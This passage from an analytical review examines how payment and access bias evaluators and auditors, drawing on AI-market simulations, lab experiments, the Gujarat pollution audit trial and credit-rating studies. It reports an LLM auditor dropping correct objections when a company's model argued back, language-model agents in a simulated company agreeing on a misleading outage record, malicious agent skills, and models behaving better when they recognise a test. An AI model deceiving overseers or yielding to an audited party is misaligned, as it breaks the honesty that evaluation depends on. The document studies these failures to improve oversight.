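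Even then, once developers are safe out of habit, an evaluator that cuts corners earns 1.2 and a careful one earns 0.2, so some evaluators cut corners and some developers become unsafe again. A payment above about 2.8 would keep evaluators careful even when developers are always unsafe. Bova and colleagues advise against paying much more than the minimum, because evaluators would then also slow down developers whose risks are too small to justify the delay.

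The weakest assumption is that the government always discovers what a cheap evaluator missed. If it found out only one time in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government able to monitor developers independently, but a government with that ability has less need of private evaluators. They still prefer private evaluators to direct government testing. In their model, direct testing makes every developer in the dilemma zone safe but also holds back many developers outside it. Their preference depends on disasters hurting mainly the company that causes them. When they add large harms to outsiders to the model, holding developers back matters little by comparison, which removes much of the case against direct testing.

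The evaluators in the model are negligent rather than bribed, and the paper leaves collusion and capture to future work. The vigilant payment would be a weak defence against bribery, since the prize is worth 100 to a developer and the evaluator stands to lose only 1.2 in the same units. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), also tests the effect of market size. Having only 10 evaluators changes nothing, but having only 10 developers weakens the benefit of paying evaluators, which is discouraging for a field with a handful of leading developers.

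The argument against bounties probably applies to real evaluators better than the numerical results do. Bova and colleagues point out that a rating system that trusted evaluators more for each problem they reported would act as a bounty, and would tempt them to exaggerate when developers were behaving well. Anthropic has proposed grading AI evaluators, and any such system would have to avoid this incentive.

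### An evaluator that sells to the companies it scores

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fuller market with six fictional developers, one evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, four types of funder and the media. Each run lasts 40 rounds, with each round representing a month, and developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product. In some runs all decisions follow fixed rules, while in others language models decide for the developers, funders and regulator.

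The paper is mainly about keeping test questions secret, but an appendix examines an evaluator that starts selling services to the developers it scores. A developer can pay for extra attempts at a benchmark and keep the best result. Paying also buys early access, which moves the developer's estimate of how a new benchmark weights different skills 70% closer to the true weights. Developers with rich parent companies get an allowance to spend on attempts. The motivating example is Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of its model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

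The evaluator never falsifies a score. Its customers do their evaluator shopping within a single evaluator, and the best of ten honest but noisy scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. (The paper's approximation gives 2.1, which is too much for so few attempts.)

Selling services raised market concentration in the rule-based runs and lowered it in the language-model runs, but neither direction is established. Dave and colleagues measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. In the rule-based runs, repeated with 30 random seeds, concentration rose by 0.041, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The language-model runs used only two seeds, and concentration fell by 0.019 with one and 0.039 with the other. One possible reason for the difference is that the rules let developers spend a set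 share of revenue plus their allowance on attempts, which favours richer developers, while the language models chose how many attempts to buy.

The results focus most on Apex, a stand-in for Anthropic that starts with the best safety record and puts 30% of its budget into safety. In the two language-model comparisons, Apex's market share was 6.9 and 9.3 percentage points higher when the evaluator sold services, and the share of its budget going to safety was 2.2 points lower both times. Average safety spending across all developers fell by about one point. Based on the rule-based work, Dave and colleagues had expected capture to move customers towards developers that invest in safety. Apex did gain customers, but Dave and colleagues attribute this to its skill at filling the extra slots, regardless of its safety spending. They report no rule-based figures for Apex, so the two methods can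 be compared only on concentration.

These effects are small and come from only two comparisons. In one ordinary run without capture, a single serious incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 points in a month. It is also uncertain whether the extra slots caused the effects, because Apex's allowance for attempts was only 0.3, compared with 2.0 for each of the two richest developers.

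Selling services also widened the gap between benchmark scores and customers' satisfaction, by about 0.01 in both comparisons. The simulation's design nearly guarantees a wider gap, because buying attempts raises a developer's score without improving its model. The simulation also leaves out the main thing that might restrain such an evaluator, since there is only one evaluator and customers cannot stop trusting it when its scores mislead them.

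### Auditors who put down a deposit

AI agents such as Claude Code can load skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that anybody can publish. Some are malicious. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee of auditors vote on each skill before agents can load it. Each auditor deposits tokens, earns a reward for voting with the committee's final verdict, and loses part of the deposit for voting against it.

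In the simulation, 20 auditors start with 100 tokens each, and five of the 20 are malicious. Each round draws five auditors to vote on a skill. A correct vote earns 0.56 tokens and an incorrect one costs 1.12. After 600 rounds the balances were:

| Type of auditor | Share of votes that are correct | Final balance | Balance the payoffs alone predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 189 | 184 |
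| Mostly honest | 80% | 148 | 134 |
| Malicious but stealthy | 50% | 35 | 58 |
| Openly malicious | 30% | 0 | 8 |

The last column assumes that each auditor votes 150 times, the average. The simulation gives much the same ranking with a wider spread, so most of the result follows from the payoffs. Because the penalty is twice the reward, auditors make money only if they are right more than two thirds of the time. An auditor who took bribes on one vote in five would look exactly like the mostly honest type and would make money even without counting the bribes.

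Shen and colleagues chose the size of the penalty with this trade-off in mind. At 1.5 times the reward, auditors who are right only 65% of the time still profit. At four times, auditors who are right 80% of the time lose about 65 tokens over 600 rounds, which would drive away useful but imperfect auditors. The proposed rules are harsher on newcomers than the main simulation, which pays every auditor the full reward. Under the rules, rewards grow with an auditor's reputation, and a newcomer gets a tenth of the full amount, so it would have to be right about 95% of the time to break even at first.

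The larger problem is who decides which votes are correct. The simulation judges votes against the truth, but the real committee would judge them against its own verdict. If panels of five are drawn at random from 20 auditors, dishonest auditors would hold a majority on about 7% of panels when five of the 20 are dishonest, and on about 30% when eight are. On those panels the honest auditors pay the penalty and the dishonest ones collect the reward. Shen and colleagues limit this by giving auditors with good records more votes, and in a separate simulation with 20% to 40% of auditors colluding, accuracy improved over 100 rounds. But they assume throughout that honest auditors hold most of the voting power.

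They also assume that no briber would pay more than the penalty. A briber who can buy a majority does not need to pay that much, because auditors on the winning side lose their deposits only if somebody later proves the skill malicious. In that case, 30% of the money goes to the person who found the evidence and 40% to the auditors who had voted against. This is close to a vigilant payment, and it suits skills, which are small and widely used. For a rare danger in a frontier model, proof might arrive after the auditors had taken their deposits and left.

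### Auditors that listen to the company

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026), Rohit Krishnan had one language model act for a company and another audit it, with no money changing hands. He ran 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. In each, the company had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a first verdict, the company's model usually got a chance to reply, and the auditor then gave a final verdict.

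In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers, and the auditor objected. The company's model admitted the gap in the evidence but argued that it was reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and leave the weakness to follow-up tests. The auditor then changed its verdict to compliant. It dropped a correct objection like this, without seeing new evidence, in about 12% of cases. Telling the auditor to stay independent and not to mistake confidence or polish for evidence cut the rate to 4%. All the remaining failures were in cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses.

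When the company could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. That is suggestive, but an auditor with a true failure rate of 12% would still make no wrong approvals in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Krishnan does not say how many cases lie behind the 12% failure rate or the 4% rate with the reminder. If there were 50 each, the reminder would have reduced the failures from six to two. He also made every case borderline, so the 12% does not measure how often ordinary audits fail. A few of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, since the policy in the small-business case allowed for weaknesses that the company disclosed.

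The experiment is most useful as an example of compromise without a motive. The auditing model had no fee or future access to protect, and it had already found the problem. Krishnan suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if the company supplies evidence that answers it, or if the auditor explains why the requirement no longer applies. He concedes that this rule is very strict, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons after hearing the same facts described differently. Human evaluators could adopt the rule too, and if they published their first findings alongside the final ones, readers could check whether they had followed it.

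### How far to trust the results

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes that a plausible policy would defeat itself. Bova and colleagues showed, without needing realistic numbers, that bounties stop being paid out once developers adapt to their evaluators. The result depends on developers being able to tell careful evaluators from careless ones, which is likely when they hire the evaluators themselves.

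Simulations are weaker evidence of how often a mechanism operates, because the designer chooses the conditions. Krishnan is unusually open about this in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, which describes an earlier simulation without an auditor. Five language models running a fictional company settled on a misleading record of a customer's outage, while a single model given the same job did not. Krishnan had first tried several scenarios that did not produce the effect. In some, the temptation to lie was so obvious that the models stayed cautious, and in others, his instructions accidentally coached them towards honesty. Readers who saw only the scenario that worked would overestimate how easily such failures arise, just as they would be misled by a developer that ran five evaluations and published only the one its model passed.

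Language models are also doubtful substitutes for people. Dave and colleagues cite reviews finding that simulated people tend to behave like an average person and vary less than real people do, so a simulated market may have too few stubborn auditors and too few dishonest players. They call their own simulation a source of hypotheses. They say the decisive test would be to predict what happens in a real market, but that this is out of reach because nobody can observe developers' true capabilities.

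These simulations cannot be used to estimate c, the share of evaluators who are compromised, because their designers set it. In the committee simulation, for example, Shen and colleagues made five of the 20 auditors malicious. Estimating the real share, and how much it changes when a different party pays the auditor, requires studying human auditors whose work someone can check.

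## Laboratory and field experiments with paid auditors

The most direct evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then remeasured the same pollution. Laboratory experiments are less like real audits, but they let researchers control who can alter a report, whom an adviser works for, and what readers know about both.

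### Senders who can alter their messages

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the persuasion models on 384 students at New York University. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. One student, the sender, earned $2 if another student, the receiver, guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. The sender first announced a rule that set which message she would send for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. The computer used the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise used the changed one. Both students knew this probability, which is the sender's credibility (x in the central bank example).

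A receiver should guess red only if red is at least as likely as blue, so a "red" message needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2. The ratio cannot exceed 1/c, so it is always below 2 when more than half of messages are open to tampering. Messages should therefore be uninformative at 20% credibility. At 80% they should be as informative as at 100%, because the sender can announce a stricter rule, as the leader did in the central bank example.

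Half of the sessions used a variant in which senders could stay silent but could not lie. The models predict the reverse for these sessions. A sender with little credibility should reveal everything, because receivers treat silence as bad news. A fully credible sender can announce that she will stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that the two colours are equally likely when she is silent. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect reasoner would make after seeing the message. A correlation of 0 means that the message gave no information about the colour, and 1 means that it revealed the colour.

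| Credibility | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Truth or silence: predicted | Truth or silence: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The informativeness of messages changed in the predicted directions. When senders could lie, their messages conveyed no information at 20% credibility and about as much at 80% as at 100%. Receivers largely ignored the announced rule when the computer would probably not follow it, and relied on it when the computer was certain to.

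The effect sizes did not match the predictions, though, mainly because of the senders. At 80% credibility, about 30% of their strategies amounted to announcing that they would say "red" whatever the ball's colour and then doing so, which persuades nobody. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, since these senders acted as if their announcements were not binding. Receivers also lost some information. At full credibility, their guesses had a correlation of 0.22 with the ball's colour, compared with 0.34 for a perfect reasoner.

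The models predict that the ban on lying makes no difference at full credibility, but in the experiment it more than doubled informativeness, from 0.34 to 0.77. An AI evaluator that publishes its raw test logs is under something like this ban, because it can leave results out but cannot easily invent them. The experiment suggests that such a rule could help readers even where it is redundant in theory.

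Unlike readers of system cards, these receivers knew the sender's credibility and learned the ball's colour after each of 25 rounds. The experiment also had no evaluator, since the sender did the tampering herself. It therefore tests how sponsors and readers reason, but does not show whether a paid evaluator would give in to pressure from a sponsor.

### Judgements that follow the client

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The first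 group's own valuations were also a little more favourable to the company, but that difference could easily be chance.

No money or client was at stake, and the auditors had reasons to be on guard. The consent form's title included "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. A line of text still shifted their approvals, which suggests that bias toward a client is easy to trigger, though an eight-point shift on deliberately borderline cases is not large.

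The other two experiments tested whether people can drop a bias when paid to. In the first, 56 members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, they privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their figure was close to that of eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

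Agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business from the client. The pay scheme made no detectable difference to their private estimates, although with so few agents only a large difference would have shown up. It did affect their advice. Only 17% of agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and two thirds of the changes they proposed moved the valuation further in the client's favour.

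In the last experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the same flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The private estimates were again far apart, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. More than half of the agents bet money that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only a quarter were right.

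Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier penalties for fraud, like those in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, will not correct a bias whose size people do not know. A flat fee did not correct it either while the agent still worked for one side. This would make a ban on contingent fees for AI evaluators less protective than it looks. But the agents began as open partisans, unlike evaluators, and the professional auditors, whose position was closer to an evaluator's, showed a much smaller effect. A few minutes of small talk is also a poor substitute for the months an embedded evaluator might spend at a developer.

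### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the first that AI evaluators have adopted, through AEF-1, but it can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. The guessers earned money for accuracy, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, they exaggerated more. Some apparently felt that the warning gave them moral licence to do so, and some inflated their advice because they expected guessers to discount it. Guessers did discount it, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

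In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both motives in further experiments. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later version in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, attribute the disagreement to experimental design. Some experiments include feedback, sanctions or social norms that might restrain advisers in real life. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, the field they have in mind, a doctor with a conflict of interest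 may be sincere, so a patient warned of the conflict has little idea what to correct for.

If the critics who worry about familiarity and access are right, AI evaluators are more like the doctors than the lying advisers. To discount an evaluator's report properly, a reader who knows of the evaluator's conflict of interest would also need to know how often evaluators with that conflict let it affect their reports, and by how much. The coin-jar results also don't fully apply to AI evaluation, because a standing public statement of funding is different from a warning attached to one piece of advice, and an evaluator has less room to inflate a test score than an adviser has to inflate a guess.

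### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

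Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try something else. Their trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. A random half of the plants, the control group, went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

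- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

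For comparison, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some control plants near the end of the second year. The auditors of those plants had not been told to expect any.

Auditors the plants had chosen reported far less pollution than the backcheckers found. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the backcheckers found 59%. The auditors placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the backcheckers found only 19%. A false reading just below the limit is less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one showing a spotless plant. Across all pollutants, auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than backcheckers to report a reading within the limit. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

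These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an auditor's report was. The first two rows of the table follow from the trial's estimates. The others depend on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
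| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a passing reading | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that a passing reading was genuine | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a passing reading was about as strong evidence of compliance as it would have been if 65% of auditors had passed everything and the rest had made no mistakes. Under the reform, the equivalent share was 14%. These values of c are based on measurements, and they show that c fell by a factor of more than four when someone other than the audited company chose, paid and checked the auditors.

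In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked both for plants under the reform and for plants that had hired them. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reform. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this difference. The comparison is less precise for the size of the underreporting. Across all auditors, the reform removed nearly 70% of it, but within the same firms the estimated reduction is smaller and could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

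Many of these firms misreported for clients who had hired them but reported much more honestly for clients they had been assigned, so c may not be the share of evaluators who are dishonest by character. If AI evaluators are similar, an evaluator's record of accurate reports for a government would be weak evidence that its reports for a developer that pays it are accurate.

Plants may have caused some of the gap between audit and backcheck readings. They knew when auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, but they could not prepare for a backcheck. An honest auditor would then have recorded misleadingly low pollution, just as an honest AI evaluator might record misleadingly good results if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. But advance notice would not produce so many readings just below the limit, and it cannot account for the improvement under the reform,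 because those plants also knew their audit dates.

Missing reports are another reason to doubt the result. Only about 70% of plants submitted an audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close a plant for not submitting one. The two groups submitted at similar rates, but the dirtiest plants that chose their own auditors seem to have been among those that did not submit. The conclusion still held when Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for which plants had submitted, though the improvement shrank from 23 points to 19.

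### Why the plants polluted less

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had submitted reports. Plants under the reform emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping those readings because those plants had long records of violations.

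The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity and water for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it ordered or threatened this more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where an accurate report would lead to a severe penalty. Presumably, more honest evaluations would likewise not make AI developers more careful if nobody acts on bad results.

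More scrutiny alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the trial's funder, gives preliminary results for a second reform that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

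The paper on the trial tentatively estimates the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. It cautions that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work

Every plant under the reform got all the changes together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would choose lenient ones. Backchecks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in work. Without backchecks, auditors could keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant.

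There is weaker evidence, from outside the random comparison, that two parts of the reform mattered individually. Reported pollution at plants under the reform jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, while reports from control plants stayed flat. This does not prove that the bonus caused the jump, since anything else that changed for only one group at that moment would look the same. Backchecks also seem to have made auditors more accurate. Auditors who had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at control plants, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those too.

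Auditors in the scheme probably reported more honestly mainly because most of the reward for lying had gone, since a plant that liked its report could not hire the auditor again. Higher profits were probably not the main reason. These auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than control plants paid, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping that work. An honest auditor in the scheme may therefore have earned slightly less per audit than a dishonest one outside it. The scheme would also last only two years, so its auditors had little extra income to lose if caught lying.

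The backchecks were well suited to catching auditors who falsified repeatedly. Each visit had a one in five chance of being repeated by the checkers, so an auditor who falsified ten visits had an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. A single mismatch is weak evidence of falsification because pollution changes from day to day, so the researchers scored each auditor on its average error over many readings. The engineering colleges that did the checking could not take these plants as clients, so they had no business to gain by being lenient. The regulator also could not use the results to punish a plant. Duflo and colleagues still think the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

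### What a reputation for accuracy earned

Some auditors were accurate even under the old system, which is odd if plants wanted lenient ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, compared the 17 audit firms, out of 45, that control plants had hired and the colleges had backchecked. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the backcheckers found, seven by more than chance could explain. The other two were not detectably biased in either direction. The worst firm's readings were 1.5 standard deviations too low. The differences between firms were much too large to be due to chance, so classifying auditors only as honest or compromised would have hidden most of the variation.

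The better firms seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ranking was associated with about 2,800 rupees more per audit, or 12% of the average fee. Many of these firms also worked as environmental consultants, and the same difference in rank was associated with about 9,200 rupees more for consulting. With only 17 firms, neither estimate for the control plants is statistically distinguishable from zero. The consulting premium becomes marginally significant when plants under the reform are included.

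Clients of accurate firms were also less likely to receive costly penalties from the regulator. In a typical year, about 23% of plants received one, such as a closure order, a disconnection or an order to install equipment. The same step up the ranking was associated with a drop of about five percentage points, or a fifth. This estimate is statistically stronger, but it is probably less reliable than it looks because Duflo and colleagues did not adjust it for uncertainty in measuring each firm's accuracy, as they did the pay estimate.

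They think signalling is the best single explanation. The head of the regulator told them that the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. A fairly clean plant could pay a little extra for a strict auditor to show the regulator that it had nothing to hide. Dirtier plants all chose lenient auditors, whose reports met the legal requirement even though nobody believed them. This is close to the separating market described earlier.

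One of their own results fits this explanation badly. Plants audited by accurate firms also received fewer penalties under the reform, to about the same extent, even though the researchers had assigned those auditors at random, so the plants could not signal anything by choosing them. Perhaps the regulator went easier on any plant whose report carried a trusted name, or perhaps better auditors gave better advice on cutting pollution. The link did not weaken after controlling for how dirty each plant had been before the trial, which counts against the idea that accurate firms had cleaner clients, though past inspections are a rough measure of that.

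If the regulator did go easier on plants with trusted auditors, an auditor's good reputation would have a drawback for readers, because it would shield dirty plants as well as clean ones. The equivalent in AI would be a respected evaluator whose involvement reassures a ministry before anyone has read the findings.

The market did not reward accurate auditing enough to make it common. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the working paper that preceded the published trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) report that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting. They also found that auditors misreported most on the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, which is where the regulator most needed reliable reports.

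### Differences from AI evaluation

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and several features of the trial would be hard to reproduce for AI. The regulator could close a plant that refused an audit, whereas most AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily. If a central fund paid AI evaluators, developers would no longer control the evaluators' income but would still control their access to unreleased models.

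Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors. Any certified firm in Gujarat could measure soot, but AI evaluators specialize, and SecureBio cannot do METR's work. A developer would also have to teach each new evaluator how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues foresee this problem for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Longer assignments, however, would give an evaluator more time to become friendly with the developer.

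The accuracy bonus also depended on having enough data. Researchers could rank some 30 audit firms by average error because each had filed dozens of readings. Ranking AI evaluators this way would be harder, because a few dozen of them report on a handful of leading developers and many of their findings are not measurements.

The largest difference from AI evaluation is that someone in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same thing. Parts of an AI evaluation can also be repeated. A second team could rerun a benchmark, or try the same attacks on the same version of a model, and compare success rates. Because models answer differently from one run to the next, the team would have to judge the first evaluator on averages, as in Gujarat. A regulator has the power to demand the access this requires.

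But an evaluator must also decide whether a model's odd behaviour was a harmless mistake or an attempt to deceive, and whether four days of testing justify calling a risk low. These judgements resemble the borderline cases that Moore and colleagues gave their auditors, which had no right answer. If a second evaluator disagreed, nobody could tell which one was biased. A backcheck could catch an evaluator that made up a score, but would probably miss one that favoured the developer in every doubtful case.

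## Evidence from credit ratings and financial audits

Credit ratings and company audits, like many AI evaluations, are judgements that the judged party usually pays for. Unlike AI evaluations, they have left decades of records, and a borrower's default is public evidence that its rating was too generous. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D for default, with smaller steps called notches. Ratings of BBB− or better count as investment grade, and some pension funds and money market funds are not allowed to hold anything lower. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate credit rating. Borrowers with better ratings pay less interest, so issuers (the companies or banks that sell the debt) care a great deal about their ratings.

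### What a paying client gets

Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment caused the change.

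Rating agencies also favour clients that give them more business. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) examined securities that banks had built from pools of mortgages and other loans between 1999 and 2011. Issuers divided their business unevenly among agencies; Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more than Fitch. Efing and Hau converted each deal's ratings into the interest premium that investors normally demanded for such ratings, and controlled for the quality of the underlying loans. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the premium implied by that agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. The favours were larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as the rating models of Bolton and colleagues would predict. The final sample of 672 deals was mostly European, and the method measures only favours to some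 clients relative to others, so it would not detect excessive generosity to all clients.

Big clients may have better loans in ways the data miss. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. In one $2.25 billion credit facility, Walt Disney's rate stayed the same if its rating fell from A+ to A, but a further fall to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. The agency's stake in pleasing the client therefore changes from one notch to the next while the client and the loan stay the same. Across 1,988 loans between 2000 and 2016, agencies downgraded a borrower in 2.6% of quarters on average. A downgrade that was one standard deviation more costly to the borrower was about 0.67 percentage points less likely, a reduction of 26%. Costlier downgrades also came about 155 days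 later.

The reluctance was stronger when the agency's own rating set the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana also checked whether borrowers with more at stake were hiding bad news from the agencies. Commodity prices halved between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, which no oil or mining company could hide. The agencies did downgrade such companies, but mainly those that a downgrade would cost little. The sample contains only 16 of these downgrades, so the test is suggestive at best.

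Rating agencies also sell advice and other services. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker report that in India, an agency that earned fees for these services from an issuer rated its securities 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, and that the gap widened with the fees. Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought these services defaulted more often, so the higher ratings were probably favours rather than a result of the agency knowing more good things about its clients.

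The effects in these studies are mostly fractions of a rating notch. Agencies seem to have favored issuers in doubtful cases, and critics of AI evaluators fear that dependence on access will lead evaluators to favor developers in a similar way. The problem was much worse for complex mortgage products.

### Investors as paying clients

If issuers' money biases ratings, agencies that investors pay should do better, and some do. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk and ranked borrowers less accurately than Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. According to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Strobl and Xia also made a comparison with an investor-paid agency and concluded that the issuer-pays model inflates corporate ratings. That paper itself compares S&P with Egan-Jones,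 which investors pay, and finds that among companies with the same S&P rating, those that S&P had rated more generously than Egan-Jones were riskier.

However, *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with the three large issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. S&P may still be too generous when it rates higher than Egan-Jones, even though it is stricter on average. Payment alone cannot explain the differences among the three issuer-paid agencies.

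Investors can also want favourable ratings. Regulators base an insurance company's capital requirements on the ratings of its bonds, so an insurer would prefer bonds that have both high interest rates and good ratings. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones gives more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. Similarly, a company that wants to use an AI model and needs a report to satisfy its own regulator may not want a strict evaluator, and having that company pay for the evaluation would not make the report more reliable.

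### Ratings that departed from the agency's own analysis

The clearest evidence of rating inflation comes from comparing an agency's ratings with what its own analysis implied. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank sells to investors in slices. The safest slice is paid first and usually gets a AAA rating, so the bank wants that slice to be as large as possible. One of the three large agencies used a model to calculate how large it could be.

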